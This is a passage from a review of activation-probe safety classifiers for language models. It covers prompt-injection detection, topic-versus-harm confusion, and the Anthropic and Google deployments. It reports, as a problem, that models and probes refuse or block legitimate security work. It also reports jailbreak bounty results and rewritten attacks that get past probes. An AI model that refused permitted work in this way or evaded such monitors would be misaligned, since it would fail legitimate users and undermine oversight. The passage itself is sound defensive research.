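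Fomin and Elad David, who co-wrote two follow-up studies, work at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Zenity Labs compares the company's classifier with free alternatives from Meta. Despite this commercial interest, the drop in scores on unseen data is fairly credible, because it makes Zenity's own method look worse and because Wang et al. and Majhi et al. also found steep drops.

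At equal false-positive rates, the probe caught more prompt injections hidden in outside material than Llama Guard 3 did, but fewer than Prompt Guard 2. At Llama Guard's false-positive rate of 3.0%, the probe caught 60.4% of these attacks and Llama Guard caught 27.4%. At Prompt Guard's rate of 0.4%, the probe caught 20.5% and Prompt Guard caught 37.3%. Fomin writes in the paper's introduction that the probe leads Meta's detectors in this comparison, which is not true of Prompt Guard. On plain harmful requests, Llama Guard did far better than the probe, catching 97.4% against 63.9%.

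### Do dataset shortcuts explain the gap?

A dataset shortcut is a feature that helps a head only because it identifies where a prompt came from. For example, if every email in the training data is harmless, a head can lower its error by treating email formatting as a sign of safety. This is easy when all the prompts in a dataset have the same label, because recognising the dataset is enough to know the label. Fomin found that a logistic regression trained on the activations correctly identified a prompt's source 89.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

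To look for individual shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any given token. The one for Llama has 131,072 features, and about 47 are active at a time. Ideally, each corresponds to a concept that people can recognise, such as role-play or garbled text. Fomin trained a head on these features and then measured how much each weight depended on any single dataset:

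retention(j) = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j in a head trained on all the data, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out. A feature whose weight never changes has a retention of 1. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when a particular dataset was left out.

Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama and 22 of 50 on Gemma. The count depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it would be 7 at 0.3 and 28 at 0.7.

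Removing these shortcut features did little to improve the poor results on new datasets. Without the 14 shortcuts, the average AUROC on the datasets with both kinds of prompt went from 0.867 to 0.866. Removing the 22 shortcuts on Gemma raised accuracy by only 0.7 points. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap, and suggests that other features make up for the removed ones.

This result complicates Wang and colleagues' explanation but does not refute it. Removing 14 features leaves more than 130,000, and many of them may carry the same information about a prompt's source. Alternatively, the attacks in a new dataset may be different, so that even a head without shortcuts would miss some of them. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

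Fomin also tried to remove information about the source dataset more thoroughly, by deleting the 16 activation directions that best identify it. Accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points on average, while deleting 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. The effects on individual datasets were large. Detection rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a collection of injections in emails, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

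The likely reason is that when a dataset contains only attacks, the directions that identify it also carry information about attacks, so deleting those directions removes some of that information. Erasing group mentions from toxicity embeddings is risky for the same reason. Fomin tried seven remedies in all, including giving small datasets more weight, and none improved accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

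### Asking the model to classify the prompt first

Most of these probes read the activations at a single position, the end of the user's message, which makes them sensitive to small changes in the text. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested a Llama 3.1 8B probe on messages with about three ordinary typing errors each. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the errors reduced the true-positive rate from 97.4% to 85.4%. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so an audit that reported only AUROC would have missed the problem. The errors were a stress test, and David and colleagues do not claim that real users make this particular combination.

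Adding a short fixed text after the user's message and reading the probe at the end of that text recovered nearly all of the loss. The extra text takes little compute because the model has already processed the message and only needs to process a few more tokens. The system then discards the added text, so the assistant's reply stays the same.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, then asked what the added text should say. They ran leave-one-dataset-out tests with three language models on 13 benchmarks, nine of which contain malicious prompts. One version of the text told the model to begin its answer by classifying the input as malicious or benign. Another gave the same instruction but called the classes "A" and "B" without defining them. Other versions contained an irrelevant fact or asked the model to read the message carefully.

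The table gives averages over the nine benchmarks with malicious prompts.

| Language model | Measure | No added text | Classes "A" and "B" | Classes "malicious" and "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC | 0.898 | 0.934 | 0.936 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | True-positive rate | 30.9% | 22.5% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | AUROC | 0.917 | 0.944 | 0.949 |
| Gemma 4 12B | True-positive rate | 17.8% | 35.3% | 42.0% |
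| Qwen3.5 9B | AUROC | 0.942 | 0.953 | 0.947 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | True-positive rate | 30.2% | 34.4% | 34.7% |

(The true-positive rates are for a false-positive rate of 1%.)

Naming the real classes raised AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen. The meaningless labels worked just as well, and on Llama and Gemma a statistical test confirmed that the two versions scored within two points of each other. David and Fomin conclude that the improvement in ranking comes from asking the model to classify at all, rather than from telling it what to look for. The improvement was largest where the original probe was weakest, and it also appeared in probes that combine many positions, the kind Google uses in production.

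The wording does matter, however. On Llama, asking the model to classify the prompt's grammar raised AUROC by 2.0 points, while asking about its length lowered it by 1.6. On Gemma, even the irrelevant fact raised AUROC by 1.3 points, so part of the benefit there comes from applying the probe at a later position.

For an operator who can tolerate few false positives, the meaning of the labels mattered a great deal on Llama. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 50.5% of the malicious prompts from unseen datasets with the real class names, which was the best result. It caught only 22.5% with "A" and "B", fewer than with no added text. David and Fomin warn that this measure is noisy, but the real names did better on all nine benchmarks.

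David and Fomin acknowledge that none of this shows the probe detects harm, and they note that the added text is itself an instruction pattern of the kind Wang and colleagues warned about. They argue that the meaningless labels at least rule out trigger words as the source of the improvement, since "A" and "B" contain no vocabulary associated with attacks. But this rules out only the words in the added text. The user's message is unchanged, and asking for a classification may make its alarming words easier for the probe to detect.

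High scores on these benchmarks also do not show that a probe can distinguish a harmful request from a legitimate one on the same topic. David and Fomin compared the malicious prompts with a shared pool of harmless ones, drawn largely from general chats and instructions. A probe could therefore rank the two groups well on every unseen dataset by recognising dangerous subjects or the way people write attacks.

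## Harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic

A detector that responds to dangerous subjects will also block legitimate requests from people who work on them, such as security staff, content moderators and fraud investigators. Schwarz (2026) measured this problem in *The Entanglement Wall*, using pairs of requests that share a topic but differ in whether the requested action is harmful. The probes in the study were almost perfect on ordinary test data, but most blocked nearly all the legitimate requests in the main set of pairs.

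### What the text of a request leaves open

Two requests on the same topic can call for opposite decisions because the topic is weak evidence of the action, the target or the user's authorization. A request to explain why a phishing email works and a request to write one share most of their vocabulary. Testing a server for weaknesses is routine with the owner's permission and usually a crime without it. The text of a request normally includes the action but often omits the target and the authorization.

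OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer who wants to repair a program or from someone who wants to attack it. In *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), three security experts sorted real questions from an online security forum and selected 50 benign requests, 50 high-risk ones and 50 ambiguous ones, which had both good and bad uses or left the authorization unclear. The equal numbers are a design choice, so they don't show how common ambiguous requests are. The experts classed one request as high-risk even though the user claimed to be testing their own website.

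A head that sees only the text cannot resolve such cases. Suppose 100 people send exactly the same request, of whom 80 are defenders and 20 are attackers. All 100 get the same score, so the head either passes them all and misses 20 attackers or flags them all and blocks 80 defenders. If q is the share of legitimate senders, the lowest possible error rate on that text is

min(q, 1 − q)

Even a better encoder cannot lower it.

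Users can say they have permission, but so can attackers. Language models may even treat the statement as suspicious. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate prompts from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three language models from 2024 refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorization or a similar context, compared with 11.6% of the others.

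Removing these statements lowered the first figure to 13.7%. Part of that drop may be chance, because Campbell and colleagues describe rewriting the refused prompts, and retrying only those could lower the number of refusals but not raise it. The models are also old, and are full language models rather than small classifier heads. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a safety system will give a truthful claim of authorization the weight it deserves.

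### How Schwarz built the test

Schwarz adapted a simple kind of probe from Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*. Its direction is the difference between two averages:

u = (m₁ − m₀) / |m₁ − m₀|

score(z) = u·z

Here m₁ is the average activation vector for harmful training requests, m₀ is the average for harmless ones, and z is the vector for a new request. Llorente-Saguer reached a mean AUROC of 0.975 on 12 small language models, using only 100 examples of each kind.

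Schwarz fitted one such probe for each of five larger models, using broad collections of harmful and harmless requests. Each probe's threshold was the score that 95% of a separate sample of harmful requests exceeded. Schwarz then applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to 450 matched pairs, in four sets of 70, 120, 217 and 43.

The main test is the set of 70 pairs, with seven pairs in each of ten categories. Every request is 20 to 38 words long. A language model drafted two candidates for each pair, and Schwarz reviewed all 140 by hand, accepting 132 without changes. An invented example of such a pair is a request for a message that tricks an employee into revealing a password and a request for a checklist that helps employees recognise such messages.

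Schwarz labelled a request harmful if carrying it out would materially enable harm. Dangerous vocabulary alone did not make a request harmful, and authorization counted only if the request stated it. The pairs therefore test whether a probe recognises the requested action. They leave out the harder cases in which the text is the same and only the sender's permission differs.

The wording of the harmless requests affects how hard a paired test is. *The Safety Operator* (2026), which added 200 synthetic pairs to 100 from an existing benchmark, reports that language models almost never refused harmless prompts that openly asked about protection, but refused about 18% to 20% of those with more ambiguous wording. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third version of each task, in which the purpose is ambiguous, and reports that language models often fail to reply safely to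 all versions of a task.

### Good ranking with unusable thresholds

The table gives Schwarz's results for the main 70 pairs.

| Language model | AUROC, source data | AUROC, pairs | Pairs ranked correctly | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
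| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

The thresholds caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, about as many as Schwarz intended, but they also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. All five probes would have passed an audit that measured only the true-positive rate. Results were similar on the other three sets, where the thresholds caught 84% to 100% of harmful requests and blocked 47% to 100% of harmless ones.

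XSTest, a common test for false positives, would not have revealed the problem with legitimate work on dangerous topics either. The same probes blocked at most 3 of its 250 harmless questions, even though the questions contain alarming words. Length may explain part of the difference, since most XSTest questions are much shorter than the requests in the pairs.

Choosing a better threshold helped only partly. Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was still 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

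The probes still ranked 83% to 93% of the harmful requests above the legitimate requests they were paired with. A score can rank every pair correctly and yet be a poor filter, as an invented example shows.

| Topic | Score of harmful request | Score of harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 9 | 8 |
| Password theft | 7 | 6 |
| Fraud | 5 | 4 |
| Shoplifting | 3 | 2 |

Each harmful request scores one point higher than its harmless partner, so the classifier ranks every pair correctly. But no single threshold makes fewer than three errors on the eight requests. A threshold of 2.5 catches all four harmful requests but also blocks three of the four harmless ones, while a threshold of 8.5 blocks no harmless requests but catches only one harmful one. The AUROC is only 0.625 because it compares each harmful request with the harmless requests on every topic, and the harmful request scores higher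 in 10 of the 16 comparisons.

A different threshold for each topic (8.5, 6.5, 4.5 and 2.5) would separate harmful from legitimate requests in the invented example, but an operator would need to identify the topic of every request and have labelled examples for each topic. In use, a request arrives without a paired request on the same topic to compare it with.

Schwarz's data show a similar effect of topic. With the Llama model, a harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one 70% of the time, higher than a harmless one from the same category about 71% of the time, and higher than the harmless request paired with it 83% of the time. The score therefore seems to depend on the specific subject, which the ten broad categories do not capture.

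AUROC hid differences between probes on ordinary data as well. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Llorente-Saguer's difference of averages caught 70.6% of the harmful prompts and a direction tuned to improve the ranking caught 79.7%, although their mean AUROCs differed by only 0.007. A safety classifier with 9 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% at that rate.

### Is the limit in the activations or in the head?

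Schwarz's other experiments point to a narrower conclusion than the word "wall", which suggests a barrier that no head could cross. Schwarz trained three further kinds of head using the same source data, activations and threshold rule. The table gives the range over the five models on the main 70 pairs.

| Head | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 94–100% | 69–99% |
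| Logistic regression | 43–67% | 1–7% |
| Nonlinear support vector machine | 20–57% | 1–21% |
| Small multilayer network | 29–53% | 0–6% |

These heads instead miss many harmful requests. None of them would filter well at its threshold, but only the simplest head blocks so many legitimate requests.

For three models, Schwarz trained a logistic regression on some of the pairs and tested it on others, and it separated harmful from legitimate requests with an AUROC of 0.986 to 0.995. The same classifiers reached 0.939 to 0.982 on the sets of 120 and 217 pairs, which they had not been trained on. So the activations do contain the information needed to label these requests.

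Adding a second coordinate to the invented example shows how a head could fail to use information that the embedding contains. Suppose this coordinate measures how alarming the topic is, with the values 8, 6, 4 and 2. A head with the weights (1, −1) subtracts it from the first coordinate, which leaves 1 for every harmful request and 0 for every harmless one. Training on broad data does little to teach a head this subtraction. If the harmful examples are about malware and the harmless ones about cooking, the topic alone separates them.

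A method called whitening can learn such a correction without matched pairs. It replaces the difference of averages with

w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

where S is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. Multiplying by S⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions in which requests with the same label vary widely, as they do when they differ in topic. Schwarz fitted this head on 3,008 requests from a more varied collection, with 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories.

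The whitened head ranked all 70 pairs correctly on each of three models. At a threshold set on other requests from the same collection, it caught 94% to 97% of the harmful requests and blocked 16% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other three sets, it caught 81% to 91% and blocked 5% to 14%. These results are much better, but a security team might still find it unacceptable to block one in six harmless requests.

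They may also be slightly optimistic, because Schwarz chose this method for the threshold test after seeing how well it ranked the pairs. The training data, the input format and the way activations were combined all changed along with the head, so the experiment does not show which change helped most. It does show that activation-based filters can have lower false-positive rates than the original probes.

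The small amount of source data may have contributed to the original result. Llorente-Saguer counts 520 requests in AdvBench, the source of the harmful examples, and Schwarz set aside 320 of them to check the probes. That left at most 200 for fitting the direction and setting the threshold.

Classifiers trained on the source data using only words or short strings of letters fell even further, from AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on that data to 0.535 and 0.567 on the 70 pairs. As in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, vocabulary alone was enough for a near-perfect score on the source data. The activation probes had AUROCs of at least 0.701 on the pairs, so they had learned something beyond vocabulary that carried over.

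When Schwarz trained the word-based classifier on matched pairs, however, it reached 0.955, and adding activations to a text-only classifier brought no measurable gain. The harmful and harmless halves must differ consistently in wording, perhaps because the harmless ones more often ask the assistant to review or classify something. Heads trained on the pairs may have learned how legitimate requests are worded in this collection, so their success is weaker evidence about harm in general than their scores suggest.

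The pairs are synthetic, and one author wrote the labelling rules and reviewed every pair. Schwarz checked the labels with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which gave the same label for 94.2% of the 900 requests. Leaving out the disputed pairs changed no AUROC by more than 0.024, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the main result. The matching within pairs is less secure, because the model rated the two halves as having the same topic in 93% of its assessments but the same form of request in only 72%.

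Other developers had removed the refusal behaviour from two of the five language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. This probably matters little for ranking, because Llorente-Saguer found that such changes altered AUROC by at most 0.003, although the models tested had no more than 1.3 billion parameters. The unaltered Mistral models also blocked nearly every harmless request. Three models met all the criteria Schwarz had set in advance for the wall, while the two Qwen models gave mixed results.

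Despite the probe's failure, a language model can usually tell such requests apart. On a further set of 151 pairs, Qwen2.5 32B picked the more harmful request in 97.7% of its choices. A filter must judge each request alone, which is harder than choosing between two, so this result somewhat overstates how much usable information the probe missed.

### Two meanings of entanglement

Schwarz uses "entanglement" to mean that the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap. In an invented example, a harmless request about malware scores higher than a harmful one about shoplifting, so no single threshold can separate harmful requests from harmless ones, even though harm adds one point on every topic. With conditional entanglement, harm would raise the score on some topics and lower it on others.

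Schwarz's evidence does not support conditional entanglement, and much of it counts against it. The original direction ranked most pairs correctly, so harm usually moved the score the same way whatever the topic. A linear head trained on the pairs distinguished harmful from legitimate requests almost perfectly, and nonlinear heads did no better. The 5 to 12 pairs that each original probe ranked wrongly could include topics where the direction reverses, but they could equally be noise.

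A test for conditional entanglement would have to vary two properties independently. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with written rules in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*. Each of their 200 sets combines two rules with two cases, and each case breaks a different rule. In an invented example, one rule requires a company to delete records within 90 days and the other requires it to keep them for at least a year. Keeping a record for 400 days breaks the first rule, and deleting it after 30 days breaks the second.

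Neither the rule nor the case alone predicts the answer, and neither does the sum of a separate score for each. If the rules score r₀ and r₁ and the cases score s₀ and s₁, the two violations total (r₀ + s₀) + (r₁ + s₁). The two permitted combinations have the same total, (r₀ + s₁) + (r₁ + s₀), so the violations cannot both score higher than both permitted combinations.

Existing safety classifiers and previously fitted probes had AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.54 on this test. The best head that Sadhu and colleagues trained on the new data, a small network on Qwen3-8B's activations, reached 0.670. It classified all four combinations correctly in 11% of the sets, compared with 6.25% for guessing. A language model scored 0.507 when it had to answer immediately. When it could reason step by step, it scored 0.849 on a sample of 40 sets and got about three-quarters of them completely right.

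This is good evidence that lightweight detectors often flag cases because they sound like violations, without applying the rule. It does not establish conditional entanglement, because the activations may not contain the answer before the model has reasoned about the case. Proving it would require an embedding from which a nonlinear head can reliably predict the property and a linear head can't, as in the BlueDot puzzle discussed later.

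### Checking authorization outside the request

The text of a request does not contain evidence about its sender, so AI companies have begun to collect it. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a trial that gives security professionals access to more capable or more permissive models based on identity and trust. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company revised in October 2026, adjusts safeguards for approved users at three levels.

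Individuals and organisations can apply for the lowest level, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware. They must prove their identity and describe what they do. Only organisations can apply for the second level, which covers authorised test attacks on systems. A company with its own testing team must show evidence of its security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The highest level covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

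An earlier version of the programme's page separated activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, from those with legitimate uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Anthropic blocked both by default but let verified users apply for access to the second kind. This division makes the classifier's task easier because it only has to recognise the type of activity, which is usually clear from the text. The evidence of permission comes from the account record.

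Verification establishes who the customer is and what they have promised, but a verified tester can still name someone else's system as a target. Anthropic therefore requires most participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. It also warns approved users that its classifiers may still block work their access level allows.

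## Activation classifiers at Anthropic and Google under adversarial testing

The last two sections covered probes tested on fixed sets of prompts. Anthropic and Google have built probes to protect Claude and Gemini, where some users keep changing a request until one version gets through. Both companies published their designs and test results in January 2026.

### Reusing the model's own computation

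A probe reuses activations the language model has already computed. A linear probe on all L layers, each with an activation vector of length d, needs one multiplication and one addition for each number in those vectors, or about 2Ld operations per token.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B needs 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. Gemma itself needs about 54 billion by the same estimate, so the probe adds less than 0.001% to the computation.

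*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a probe slows a server running Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. The server holds back each token until the probe has scored it. When the probe shared one of the model's four graphics processors, output fell by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had a fifth processor to itself, output fell by only 0.6%, but output per processor was about 20% lower.

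### Combining the scores of many tokens

A probe produces a score for each token, and the filter has to turn these into one decision about the text. Let xⱼ be the activation vector at token j and sⱼ = w·xⱼ its score. For a text of n tokens, the three basic rules are

mean = (1/n) Σⱼ sⱼ

maximum = maxⱼ sⱼ

attention = Σⱼ aⱼsⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·xₖ)

In the attention rule, q is a second set of trained weights that determines how much each token counts.

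Suppose five tokens score −2, −1, 5, −2 and −2, and the filter flags totals above 0. The third token belongs to a short harmful passage. Its q·x is 3 and the others have a q·x of 0, so it gets 83% of the attention weight. The last column shows the result after adding 100 more harmless tokens, each with a score of −2 and a q·x of 0.

| Rule | Five tokens | With 100 more harmless tokens |
|---|---|---|
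| Mean | −0.4 (passed) | −1.9 (passed) |
| Maximum | 5 (flagged) | 5 (flagged) |
| Attention | 3.9 (flagged) | −0.9 (passed) |

The mean misses the passage even in the shorter text, and the attention rule misses it once the text is long enough. The maximum catches it at both lengths, but every extra token adds another chance of a false positive. If one harmless token in 100,000 exceeded the threshold, the maximum would flag 1% of harmless texts of 1,000 tokens and nearly all of those with 900,000. Developers therefore often average the scores over a short window and take the highest average.

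Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, found that learned weighting helps most on unfamiliar data. They trained heads on the activations of a small Llama model and tested them on ToxicChat. When trained on ToxicChat data, simple pooling reached an F1 of 73.5 and their most elaborate attention head reached 84.5. With training data from another collection, the scores were 53.3 and 72.9, respectively. But the attention head has 35 million parameters, compared with 3,000 for simple pooling.

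The best rule also depends on what the probe has to detect. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations, such as those about medical or investment advice, in which a language model's answer could have serious consequences. They compared six rules on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. Attention, the plain mean and an average weighted by the scores did best, while the maximum was less consistent and the last token alone did badly. This is probably because the stakes depend on the whole conversation and seldom on one phrase.

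### Probes as a first filter

The best probes of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six test collections, about as good as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, while using roughly a millionth of the compute. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. Single words could also cause errors. The probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency".

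In two-stage classification, a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and passes some cases to a slower, more accurate one, so a false positive leads only to a second check. The search for abuse images in LAION-5B worked this way. McKenzie and colleagues ranked the conversations by probe score, sent those closest to the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B gave the same AUROC when it checked 40% of the conversations as when it checked them all.

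The median works as a dividing line because half the test conversations were high-stakes. In ordinary traffic, where few are, the median would fall among clearly harmless conversations, and an operator would need another way to choose cases for the second stage. GPT-4o labeled both the training and test data, so the probes may have learned the particular way GPT-4o labels high stakes, although the researchers' own labels substantially agreed with GPT-4o's.

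### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's first system of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used two language-model classifiers rather than probes, one for prompts and one for replies. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples based on written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Later that year, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reported in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the protected model.

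In Constitutional Classifiers++, a linear probe scores the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes its reply, to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These activations reflect both the user's prompt and the reply. In experiments on the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, a probe on all layers let fewer attacks through than probes on only some layers.

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, although a harmful exchange usually begins with harmless words. Ordinary training would teach the probe to raise its score on those words too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each token t:

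loss = Σₜ wₜ · CE(y, sigmoid(zₜ)), where wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/τ)

Here zₜ is the average score over the last 16 tokens, y is the label, CE is the cross-entropy loss, and τ is a constant set to 1. If a harmful exchange had only two positions, with scores of −3 and 3, the second would get 99.8% of the weight, and the first, a harmless opening, would hardly affect training. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the weight on the highest score, so training lowers the score most likely to cause a false positive.

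When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both:

final = 0.55 · probe + 0.45 · classifier

Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which a new system scores traffic without acting on it. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. If the probe had blocked everything it escalated, the refusal rate would have been about 110 times as high.

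The table compares the system with three earlier ones that Anthropic tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (first = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
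| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the second and one-eighth as much as the third. Part of the 40-fold saving comes from a newer model and more efficient software, which had already cut the second-stage classifier's compute to a third before the probe was added. Cunningham and colleagues compare the last system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the original paper, but their own version of that original system refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the one with the probe. In their experiments, the probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

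Anthropic paid outsiders up to $35,000 to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets answers to most or all of the forbidden questions. The outsiders spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe. One person found a high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours. Nobody found a technique that produced sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

These tests are good evidence that the system is hard to break for a bounty hunter with a few dozen hours, but weak evidence that it is harder to break than its predecessors. With one success in 198,000 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the measured rates of all three earlier systems. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions between tests, changed the rewards and used the classifiers to guard different versions of Claude. The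 new system's large, well-supported advantage is that it needs less computation.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind's probes are trained to detect requests that would help with a cyberattack. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained them on activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unlike Anthropic's probes, they score only the user's input.

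Kramár and colleagues trained most of the probes on prompts of under 10,000 tokens, then tested the probes on other kinds of input. Some were long prompts containing whole software repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Other tests used conversations that became malicious only after several turns, published jailbreaks, and attacks rewritten by a language model. The table also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash itself as a classifier, prompted to detect attacks.

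| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
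| Attention within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

Long inputs hurt performance the most. The mean probe missed nearly every long attack and the attention probe missed seven in eight, as expected from the five-token example. Rules based on a maximum caught the long attacks, but several produced too many false positives. The probe that used the highest moving average flagged about one in seven long harmless prompts and three-quarters of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. One design that took the maximum for each of 20 sets of weights flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

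The design that Kramár and colleagues selected computes an attention average inside each window of ten tokens and takes the highest:

score = maxₜ [ Σⱼ aⱼsⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ ], with j running from t − 9 to t

The probe passes each activation through a small network, then combines ten sets of attention weights. It caught 97% of the long attacks without long training examples. The ordinary attention probe did just as well when trained on long prompts, but this cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, generated about 2,500 designs and also arrived at rules that resemble taking a maximum. Kramár and colleagues could not establish which of the top designs was best.

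The new designs handled long inputs better than adversarial ones. On published jailbreaks, the miss rate fell from 70.5% for the mean probe to 2.4% for the selected one. But the selected probe still missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks, about as many as the ordinary attention probe did. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

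The paper ranks classifiers by a weighted average of all the error rates. False positives on everyday prompts have a weight of 50 because attacks are rare in real traffic. The stated weight for missed attacks is 5, but the published averages fit a weight of 2. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a weighted error of 2.04%, and the selected probe has 2.64%. According to the paper, one variant outperformed every language model, but that variant's error was 2.50%, which is higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

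Combining the probe with Flash worked better than either alone. The combination passes prompts whose probe score is below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to Flash. With 8% of prompts going to Flash, it had a lower error than Flash alone, and at some settings it did so at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

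Anthropic's second stage receives only exchanges with high probe scores, so it can correct false positives but never checks exchanges with low scores. Google's rule also lets the probe flag a prompt without calling Flash. This reduces calls to Flash when the probe is confident, but any mistakes it makes in those cases reach the user.

Google has since used these findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. However, the false-positive rates come from test sets, where the selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of short everyday prompts. At that rate, a service that relied on the probe alone would wrongly flag 7,000 of every million such requests.

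### A newer probe and recorded attacks

Reflection AI's probe for Beam, which Alfano and colleagues described in November 2026, also targets cyber misuse. It has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a summary of the conversation that it updates at every token. Its training data include more than a million labelled passages from sessions in which Beam or another model used software tools.

Alfano and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation sample. On new sessions it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages, while the language model Kimi K3, calibrated the same way, caught 72.7%. For whole sessions the rates were much closer, at 94.1% for the probe and 92.6% for Kimi K3. The probe's advantage is therefore mostly in locating the harm, which matters if the system is meant to interrupt a harmful step and let the rest of the session continue.

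This required labels for individual passages. In a matched experiment, probes trained on passage labels scored 0.90 at ranking harmful requests (AUROC limited to false-positive rates up to 10%). Probes trained with one label per session scored 0.64, although they were slightly better at detecting whether a session contained any harm.

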